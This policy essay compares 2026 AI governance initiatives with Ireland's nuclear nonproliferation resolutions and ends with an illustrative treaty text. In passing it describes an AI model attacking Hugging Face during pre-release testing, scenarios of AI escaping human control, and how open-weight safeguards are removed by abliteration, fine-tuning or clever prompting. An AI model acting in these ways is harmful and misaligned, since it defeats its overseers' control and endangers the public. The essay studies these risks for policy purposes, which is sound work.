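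Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a longer explanation of Chinese policy in a conversation in New York on 25 September. He thought China remembered that it had missed the industrial revolution and then suffered a century of humiliation, and was determined not to let anyone get in its way this time. He acknowledged that he was "projecting" motives onto Beijing. If he was right, China would be suspicious of a proposal to limit the number of leading AI states unless it was sure of being one of them.

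### The incident channel

Meanwhile, the United States announced a separate arrangement with China on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It consists of a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow" and describes it as one of three levels on which AI diplomacy was moving, along with coalitions of like-minded states and UN processes.

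Such a channel lets one government warn the other that an AI system has escaped control or attacked something, before the other mistakes the event for a deliberate act. It does not limit what either may build, but it indicates that both see some danger they cannot manage alone, despite what Trump told the Assembly three days earlier. The smaller states had no part in it, although the call they had just published also asked for shared reporting of incidents.

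### Singapore's framework convention

Balakrishnan addressed the Assembly on 26 September, after the United States and China had stated their positions. Singapore had joined the Finnish-Norwegian call that week, and he now proposed something more formal. He said states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". AI might also need an institution, he said, like the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications, or the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Erdoğan of Türkiye had asked for a common legal framework in his own speech.

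A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions but leaves most specific duties to later agreements. Balakrishnan's title recalls the UN climate convention of 1992, which stated an objective, required countries to report their emissions, and created a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. It set no binding emissions limits for individual countries. The parties negotiated limits for industrial countries five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. Each state decided separately whether to join the protocol, and the United States ratified only the convention.

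This method is attractive when rivals disagree about substance, because a government can accept the general treaty without knowing what will follow. Once it has, its diplomats attend the meetings, receive the scientific reports and have to explain themselves. The 1961 Irish resolution instead named the two central promises of a future treaty but no forum for negotiating them.

Agreeing on a framework convention first and a protocol later can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, thirteen years after the climate convention, and a delay like that is too long for a technology whose developers release new models every few months. Governments moved faster on the ozone layer, agreeing on a framework convention in 1985 and on the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1987. Relatively few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were coming. Few companies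 make frontier AI either, but no substitute would give them what they are competing for.

Balakrishnan did not ask for a pause because he thought it was too late for one. He said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and cited the rivalry between the superpowers and the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already had frontier models. He compared safeguards to the brakes and traffic lights that let people drive fast cars safely, and said that all countries had to understand the rules in the same way.

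Like Aiken, Balakrishnan assumed that the leading powers would not soon give up what they had. Aiken responded by trying to limit the number of nuclear states, while Balakrishnan proposed common safety rules for everyone. His argument still leaves room for a limit like Aiken's, because companies and governments that will not stop building frontier AI might agree not to hand over the most dangerous models to others. But Singapore wants access to the technology, and Balakrishnan insisted that a lasting approach must give every state a stake in it, including those without advanced models or large arsenals.

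The comparison with the IAEA is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. The agency sets safety standards, but its inspectors in non-nuclear states mainly check that those states are keeping their NPT promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Balakrishnan proposed no comparable promise for AI. Without one, an AI agency could develop tests and compare results, but its inspectors would have much less to verify.

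### The Paris Declaration

France did not join the call in September, but it brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. The text they signed, given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions the Finnish-Norwegian call among the efforts it builds on. The call had therefore entered the diplomatic record within seven weeks. This is a modest result, because such lists are long and adding an item is easy.

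Nine states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had also joined the call. Ireland and Singapore did not sign this time, nor did Germany or the United States. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer.

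The Paris Declaration differs from the earlier texts mainly in having companies as signatories. In 1958 governments held every nuclear weapon, so a promise between governments could cover them all. A promise about frontier AI that left out the developers would depend on their home governments to enforce it, and the American government had just refused any international obligation. In the Paris Declaration, two of the leading American developers made commitments themselves.

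The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories would publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, and the governments promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

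The developers also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already admits evaluators can carry on as before. The firmest commitment is to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. A rule limited to released models would not have covered the July attack, which came from a test before any public release.

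That commitment covers only models within the developer's control. This excludes open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone may download, because the developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Anyone with a copy can also edit the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. In the declaration, the developers "acknowledge the risk" of this and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

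This sentence is the most relevant to a nonproliferation norm in any of the 2026 texts. Publishing a model's weights transfers the model to every state and private group at once, and nobody can take it back. The signatories saw this problem but did not agree to withhold any model from publication. Such an agreement would have been surprising, because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish weights and Hugging Face distributes them.

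The declaration leaves enforcement to each country, since its safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This is close to what Kratsios had recommended in September, and it creates no global regulator of the kind he opposed. The United States still did not sign. Evidently, it either objected to more than global institutions or saw the text as a step towards them.

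### The vote in the Second Committee

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted to approve a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing the Russian mission's statement, reports that the draft's title refers to support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and that its thirteen paragraphs affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. The Assembly was due to take it up in plenary session in December.

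The draft received 79 votes in favour and 57 against. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), relying on a UN press release, gives 47. Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted in favour. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway and Switzerland opposed the draft.

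The opponents gave different reasons. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue.

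The draft's supporters wanted a larger share of the technology. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses. Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister had similarly told the Security Council in September that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere.

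Some of the support was probably for the UN's role rather than for Russia, which has opposed Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons from the beginning. Mexico, for example, voted yes but asked the committee to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. The Irish resolutions of 1959 and 1960 passed with no votes against, and Austria's 2026 text on autonomous weapons had 163 votes in favour. A draft on civilian AI that fewer than half of the UN's members supported is a poor basis for a norm, but it indicates what many members of the Assembly will vote for. To win a majority for a rule on frontier AI, a small state would have to persuade governments whose main complaint is that they do not have enough of the technology.

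### Whether any of this is nonproliferation

By the standard of the Irish exchange of promises, a text has nonproliferation content if it asks someone not to build frontier AI, not to transfer it, or not to accept it from others. The call, Balakrishnan's proposal and the Paris Declaration contain no such request, and the published accounts of the Russian draft describe none. These initiatives also stop well short of some campaigners' proposals to prohibit superintelligence.

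| Text (2026) | Nearest thing to a restraint | Main requests or commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | A meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold | Testing, independent evaluation, incident reporting, and exploring a new institution |
| Singapore's proposal, 26 September | "Clear limits" on what autonomous systems can do | A general treaty on safeguards, and possibly a body to set standards |
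| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Developers able to shut down models within their control | Common evaluation methods, disclosure of risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Russian draft, November | None reported | A central role for the UN and wider access for developing countries |

This is partly a sensible response to what had happened. Aiken worried about the number of nuclear states, but the incidents of 2026 came from a company already among the leaders, in a country already ahead. Better testing might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a promise by OpenAI not to transfer its models, or by Finland not to build one, would not have.

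The danger of misuse does grow with the number of people who have a capable model. France told the Security Council that AI was making expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons available to more people. Amodei proposed to the Council that all countries agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Most governments could accept this, since they have already renounced the weapons. But a rule on use doesn't limit who may have a model, and a group that intends to break the rule can do so once it has one. This is why the nuclear treaty also controls the spread of material and equipment.

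The main obstacle is that the states making these appeals want the technology themselves. Ireland did not need a nuclear weapon, and most of the governments that voted for its resolutions were not trying to build one. In 2026 the Finnish-Norwegian text included a call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and the Paris Declaration began with the aim of making advanced AI widely available. President Macron told the Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models. In the same speech he called for the capacity to audit them and said France intended to take part in the race.

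Some experts also have a principled reason to hesitate about nonproliferation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, listed three threats for the Security Council: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. A successful nonproliferation rule would reduce misuse by limiting who has dangerous models, but it would give those who have them more power over everyone else. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, none of which requires a position on how many countries or companies should have the strongest models.

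The closest thing to a promise not to build came from a developer, OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He did not propose that anyone outside the company judge the evidence before work began, and the Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed less than seven weeks later, contains no such condition.

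## Proposals for a coalition of smaller states against superintelligence

Some researchers and campaigners ask countries to go without frontier AI, which none of the appeals that governments made in 2026 did. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that countries such as Germany, Japan or Canada could start without the United States or China. Its members would renounce superintelligence and press every other country to do the same. The paper defines middle powers as countries that cannot seriously compete in a race to superintelligence or stop the superpowers on their own.

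### Why middle powers would lose a race

The reasoning comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. It starts from the point at which AI systems do most of the work of AI research. The best AI would then also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage could only grow until nobody else could resist it. With so much at stake, the superpowers would back the race with the full resources of the state. The authors expect one of three endings:

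1. One country wins and dominates all the others.
2. The AI escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
3. A country that sees it is losing attacks the leader's research programme while it still can, and a major war follows.

A middle power loses in each case. It could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". This works only if its patron wins, keeps control of the AI, avoids a devastating war, and afterwards respects the independence of an ally that can no longer resist it. A government that gave each of these steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, would put the chance of all four at 24 per cent.

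The argument depends heavily on AI research automating itself. Its proponents accept that if progress levels off before then, access to AI no longer decides everything and the future becomes harder to predict. Others share their fear of what a winner could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

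### Who would join, and on what terms

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. A coalition of that size is meant to be large enough to put real pressure on a superpower while still being able to form without one. Before the treaty took effect, members would not have to pay for trade measures or provoke anyone.

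The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people. The twenty countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call have about 6 per cent of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Many of these governments want more access to AI but would have to accept a limit on it.

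Members would stop dangerous AI research at home and accept verification. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the treaty pursued more dangerous research, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would list the forbidden steps and the response to each in advance, and all members would respond together. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

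According to the proposal, membership would become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. At some point, one superpower could do its rival more harm by joining than by racing to build superintelligence. The last country outside would then be isolated from everyone else.

The penalties must outweigh what a superpower expects to gain by racing instead of accepting a halt that also binds its rival. Suppose it values winning at 100 and sees a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that it rates at −200. Racing is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 more than the halt, so the penalties must exceed 30. If progress raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, they must exceed 60. But if its leaders come to think that the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, racing at the original odds of winning is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and they would prefer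 the halt without any penalty.

According to the proposal, diplomatic and economic pressure under the treaty might be enough to stop a superpower if the pressure starts early, but even complete isolation may not stop one that already believes superintelligence is within reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of the superpowers, finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, though the room for one currently appears limited.

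Ireland never threatened a country that refused its proposal. Aiken tried to convince governments that restraint served their interests, and he changed his text when they objected. Penalties helped spread the NPT, but in Verdier's account the nuclear powers imposed them on weaker states. The coalition's smaller states would have to make penalties work against stronger ones.

### The MIRI draft begins with the superpowers

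The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty centred on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The paper calls for a halt that could last decades, so its plan needs both superpowers to bring in the rest of the world.

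The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Article I bars parties from developing or deploying it, or seeking to, and requires them to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. Since nobody knows which advance would produce superintelligence, the article also bans activities that "materially advance" towards it.

The draft turns this prohibition into limits on computation. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the process that sets a model's weights, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

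| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the maximum, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

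To enforce the limits, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections to look for hidden chips.

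Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would pass the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. The chip rule therefore makes a prohibited training run very slow but does much less to catch smaller runs that only require approval.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make frontier AI more capable. They think inspectors could enforce this restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

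Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially form the Executive Council by themselves. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and either could veto those of the technical body that runs the system. Other influential states might join the council later. Aiken had also suggested in 1961 that experts from the nuclear powers draft the treaty before others signed it, but he first used the General Assembly to build support among the other states. The MIRI draft starts with the powers he was trying to persuade, and adds sanctions for states that stay out.

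MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) distinguishes the draft from ordinary nonproliferation because it would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence in the first place. The essay instead compares the proposal to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany. Those allies could all see their enemy. The essay grants that the threat from superintelligence may not look as clear, but expresses hope that it will become clear in time.

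### Whether partial membership is enough

One objection to any halt is that research would continue in countries that did not join. MIRI replies that those countries would lack the chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing the processors' circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American company dominate the supply of memory for these processors.

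If members denied outsiders chips and manufacturing equipment, outsiders' existing stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research abroad. In return, members would get access to supervised computing for useful applications, and the wealthier ones would help the poorer ones with the costs. A country that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face action if it then raced for superintelligence.

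This argument is good for a coalition that includes the United States and China, as MIRI assumes, but much weaker for a coalition of middle powers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could disrupt the supply of new chips, but American companies would keep their enormous existing stock. An embargo might take years to hurt them, and the race could be over by then. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain.

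The middle-power treaty's entry requirement does not address this problem, because a coalition could reach 20 per cent of the world's output and population without any of the three countries whose exports matter most. Those three are also particularly hard to recruit because they rely on American military support.

### Pressure, defection and war

The United States could put pressure on coalition members individually. In 1960 it lobbied its NATO allies over a non-binding Irish resolution, and ten of them abstained. A coalition treaty would require far more of the same countries. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, suggests how Washington might respond. It warns that governments cannot combine membership in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. According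 to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the draft is undated and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

Under the proposal, members would share the cost of retaliation, but Washington could still offer one member lower tariffs or better access to AI if it leaves. One author has conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. These would work only while most of the other members stayed. The entry threshold only postpones the problem, because governments give up little by signing before the trade measures begin. Early signatures would therefore be almost as weak evidence of a government's resolve as Ireland's promise not to build a bomb.

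The claim to self-defence is more dangerous. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments dispute whether it ever allows them to strike first. In *Article XII* of an earlier treaty draft, MIRI relies on the same provision and argues that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Most middle powers also have no nuclear weapons, so a superpower might not believe their threat to destroy a data centre. Carrying it out could start the war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

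The authors want to publish red lines so that nobody crosses one by accident, and to act early enough that sanctions are sufficient. They can also answer that the race itself may end in war, so rejecting their plan would not necessarily keep the peace. That reply is reasonable if one accepts their account of the race, but the plan still has weak states threatening strong ones. MIRI's draft escalates in a similar way, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. It is less dangerous because the two strongest powers would usually be enforcing the rules on others.

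All of this depends on members believing the danger is real. The author who conceded the problem of defection argues that American offers would hardly tempt a government that expected to lose its independence to superintelligence even in the best case. Fear of permanent American or Chinese domination would be enough, even if the government did not expect human extinction. A superpower that expects to dominate does not share that fear, so it has to be convinced that it could lose control of superintelligence.

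Experts disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The idea has some political support. The campaign group ControlAI lists seven Canadian senators and the Bloc Québécois's MPs among those who want Canada to negotiate a prohibition, although none of them can commit the government. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who helped write the earlier paper on the race, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. However, Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence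 at home and then work with others on an agreement, so the United States would again act first.

### Helping the United States for a price

An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to do nearly the opposite, by offering the United States chips, equipment and diplomatic support and demanding continued access to frontier AI in return. The essay expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but it argues that the United States needs its allies' help because victory over China is not certain.

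The best argument for this strategy is that it gives Washington something it wants. American AI companies gain customers and foreign data centres, so they have their own reasons to support a deal. Access might also be worth a great deal to the allies. AI creates economic value when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the profit could go to those who have these other resources. Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data centre network, and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

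But an ally can bargain only while the United States still needs it, and Forethought imagines that America might eventually produce 99 per cent of the world's output. Forethought therefore proposes that middle powers keep a credible option of selling chips and equipment to China instead. Later they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. This strategy too ends up relying on threats against a superpower, although it starts with cooperation.

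As a backup, middle powers would insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The essay acknowledges that this guarantee would hold only if the American government could not retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently giving some political and military power to a machine. Allies would also have to verify that no combination of people and other AI systems could defeat it.

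Ireland did not make its support for the United States conditional on nuclear policy or threaten to turn to Moscow. It also wanted a rule that applied to all states, whereas Forethought's bargain would mainly protect the countries able to strike it. Middle powers might use their influence to demand a pause, as the essay suggests, but in the meantime they would be helping one side develop AI faster. If the main danger is losing control of AI, that help could increase the risk.

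### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings recommends a less confrontational course, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would keep buying American and Chinese technology but build enough capacity of their own to avoid relying on any single supplier. The risk of such reliance was illustrated in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

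The proposal focuses on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Europe, Japan and South Korea have strong manufacturers and valuable industrial data, and their governments are large customers. EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion of public money available for new AI computing centres. If governments committed part of their existing budgets to shared suppliers, companies could borrow against those orders and invest.

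This strategy does not require a government to believe in superintelligence, and it would be useful even if AI progress slowed. But Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Japan's leading project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether controlling their own AI is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers if the best models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and money.

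The Brookings proposal is the closest to Ireland's in tone. It notes that American companies need European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, but advises against using this as leverage because doing so would provoke the confrontation middle powers should avoid. Unlike Ireland, which asked countries to renounce a dangerous technology, Brookings asks them to acquire more of one, and nothing in its plan would stop the United States or China from building superintelligence.

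## What an Irish-style resolution on AI would have to say

None of the 2026 texts called on anyone to withhold frontier AI from others or to go without it. An Irish-style resolution would have to call for both, because a government that expects its rival to receive a dangerous model has little reason to go without one. The illustrative draft below follows the structure of resolution 1665. No government has proposed it.

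> **Illustrative draft**
>
> The General Assembly calls on all states, especially those whose developers hold the most capable AI models, to use their best endeavours to conclude an agreement, subject to verification, on these terms:
>
> 1. **Definition.** A model is covered if evaluators from at least two countries have found that, without its safeguards, it can substantially help a person with no specialist training make a biological weapon or shut down critical infrastructure.
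> 2. **Holders' promise.** States whose developers have a covered model would not transfer its weights, or the code and methods needed to reproduce it, to anyone abroad, and would stop their developers from doing so. Publishing the weights counts as a transfer.
> 3. **Security.** These states would make developers protect the weights to an agreed standard and report any theft.
> 4. **Non-holders' promise.** Other states would not train covered models or otherwise acquire their weights, and would hold everyone on their territory to the same rule.
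> 5. **Access.** Holders would let other states use covered models through services the developer supervises, and would share warnings and defensive tools.
> 6. **Duration.** The promises about each capability would last eighteen months from the day evaluators first found it in any model, and the parties could extend them.

The second and fourth terms follow the exchange of promises in Ireland's resolutions. The others deal with problems that Ireland either did not face or left to later negotiators.

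### What the text would restrict

Ireland could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because governments agreed on what one was, but they have not agreed on what counts as a dangerous AI model. Drafters could define one by the computing power used to train it, by what it can do, or by both.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a limit based on it can miss capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single index of ability. In its May 2026 data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148, and xAI's closed model Grok 4 scores 147. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model, and xAI used about 5.0 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Grok 4 and miss Kimi K2.5.

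China has proposed a mixture of criteria. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published draft rules that would require a licence to export the weights and core know-how of certain large models (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The rules would cover a model if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers among its weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first limit. Four exceed the second, but a developer can choose to stay just below it. The third depends on rankings that often differ, and it could cover a wide range of models, dangerous or not.

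A capability threshold would track the danger most closely, but tests of capability are unreliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The best approach is to use each measure for a different purpose. A model's training compute, size and public benchmark scores would determine whether it needs testing, the tests would determine whether the agreement covers it, and the restriction would apply to its weights.

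Evaluators would have to test a model without its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users of an open-weight model can get round its safeguards by training it further or prompting it cleverly. A model that passes may also become dangerous later, if someone finds a better way to use it.

### Companies as holders

Companies hold nearly all the frontier models, but the General Assembly can address only states, so a state would have to promise on behalf of its companies and have the legal power to keep that promise.

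The American government tried to use such a power in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the order plausible, though the facts were unclear. China's draft rules would give its government a similar power over weights. Neither government has accepted an international limit on transfers, but both have claimed authority they could use to enforce one.

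American free-speech law might make it hard to stop a company from publishing its model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. A short restriction on a few tested models would be easier to defend in an American court than a permanent one on all large models, which is one reason for the eighteen-month limit.

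Companies can also move. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, relocated to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The sale was reversed after a Chinese security review. According to ChinaTalk, the draft rules would require a licence for a sale like this even after the company had left China. An international text would need a similar provision, making the state where a model was trained responsible for its weights after the developer moves.

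### What counts as a transfer

NATO governments argued over whether putting an American bomb on a West German aircraft counted as transferring it. Drafters of an AI resolution would have to settle the same question for at least four routes by which AI could spread.

| Route | Difficulty | Answer in the illustrative draft |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A promise not to transfer does not bind a thief | A security standard and a duty to report thefts |
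| Open release | The weights reach everyone at once | Counts as a transfer until the restriction expires |
| Paid access | The customer gets the model's help without its weights | Permitted if the developer supervises it |
| Trained staff | People remember methods | Code and documents are covered, but employment is not |

Paid access resembles nuclear sharing, because a foreign customer benefits from the model while the developer keeps control of it and can withdraw access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the unsettled legal question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The American order treated this as an export. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, in a letter that lifted the licence requirement for these two models but did not settle the general question (Cyber Security News, 2026). China's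 commerce ministry would instead leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces outside its controls, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

The Chinese approach suits an international agreement better. A developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, and paid access gives non-holders something in return for their promise. But a customer can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation. Tech Policy Press reported that American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Supervision would therefore have to include looking for customers who collect answers in bulk.

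Staff are harder to regulate. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". A treaty that copied this rule would break up research teams and would especially harm small states with highly skilled researchers, many of whom train or work abroad. The illustrative draft covers code, training methods and saved versions of a model, much as China's rules would, but leaves people free to change jobs, so some know-how would leak.

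A developer can also rent computing power abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for large data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, even if the centres are in third countries, according to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Under the illustrative draft, a non-holder would have to stop both foreign customers and its own companies from training a covered model on its territory.

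### Open release and the four-month gap

A transfer ban that exempted open release would be much easier to negotiate but would achieve very little. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose a closed model first crosses the threshold on 1 January 2027, and the holders immediately stop every kind of transfer except open release. If the average gap applies, someone publishes an equally capable open model around 1 May. If hospitals and power companies need twelve months to prepare, they are exposed for eight months. If the ban also covers open release for eighteen months and every developer obeys it, the hospitals and power companies are ready six months before anyone may publish such a model.

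The ban with the exemption would not create even the four-month gap, which already exists because closed developers keep their weights private for commercial reasons. The promise would add something only where a developer might otherwise have given its weights to a foreign partner or government. Diplomacy is also slow compared with the gap. The Assembly endorsed the NPT six and a half years after resolution 1665, more than nineteen times as long as the gap.

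The four-month figure depends on how Epoch AI decided that two models were level. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the gap would have been six months. The average gap in index points was 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. This is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

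The true gap may be larger for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so some are missing from the index.

The average covers general ability, but the illustrative draft concerns particular dangers, so measurements of hacking ability are more relevant. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's testing centre (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a later list of findings, includes a result for that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

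| Evaluator | Ability measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
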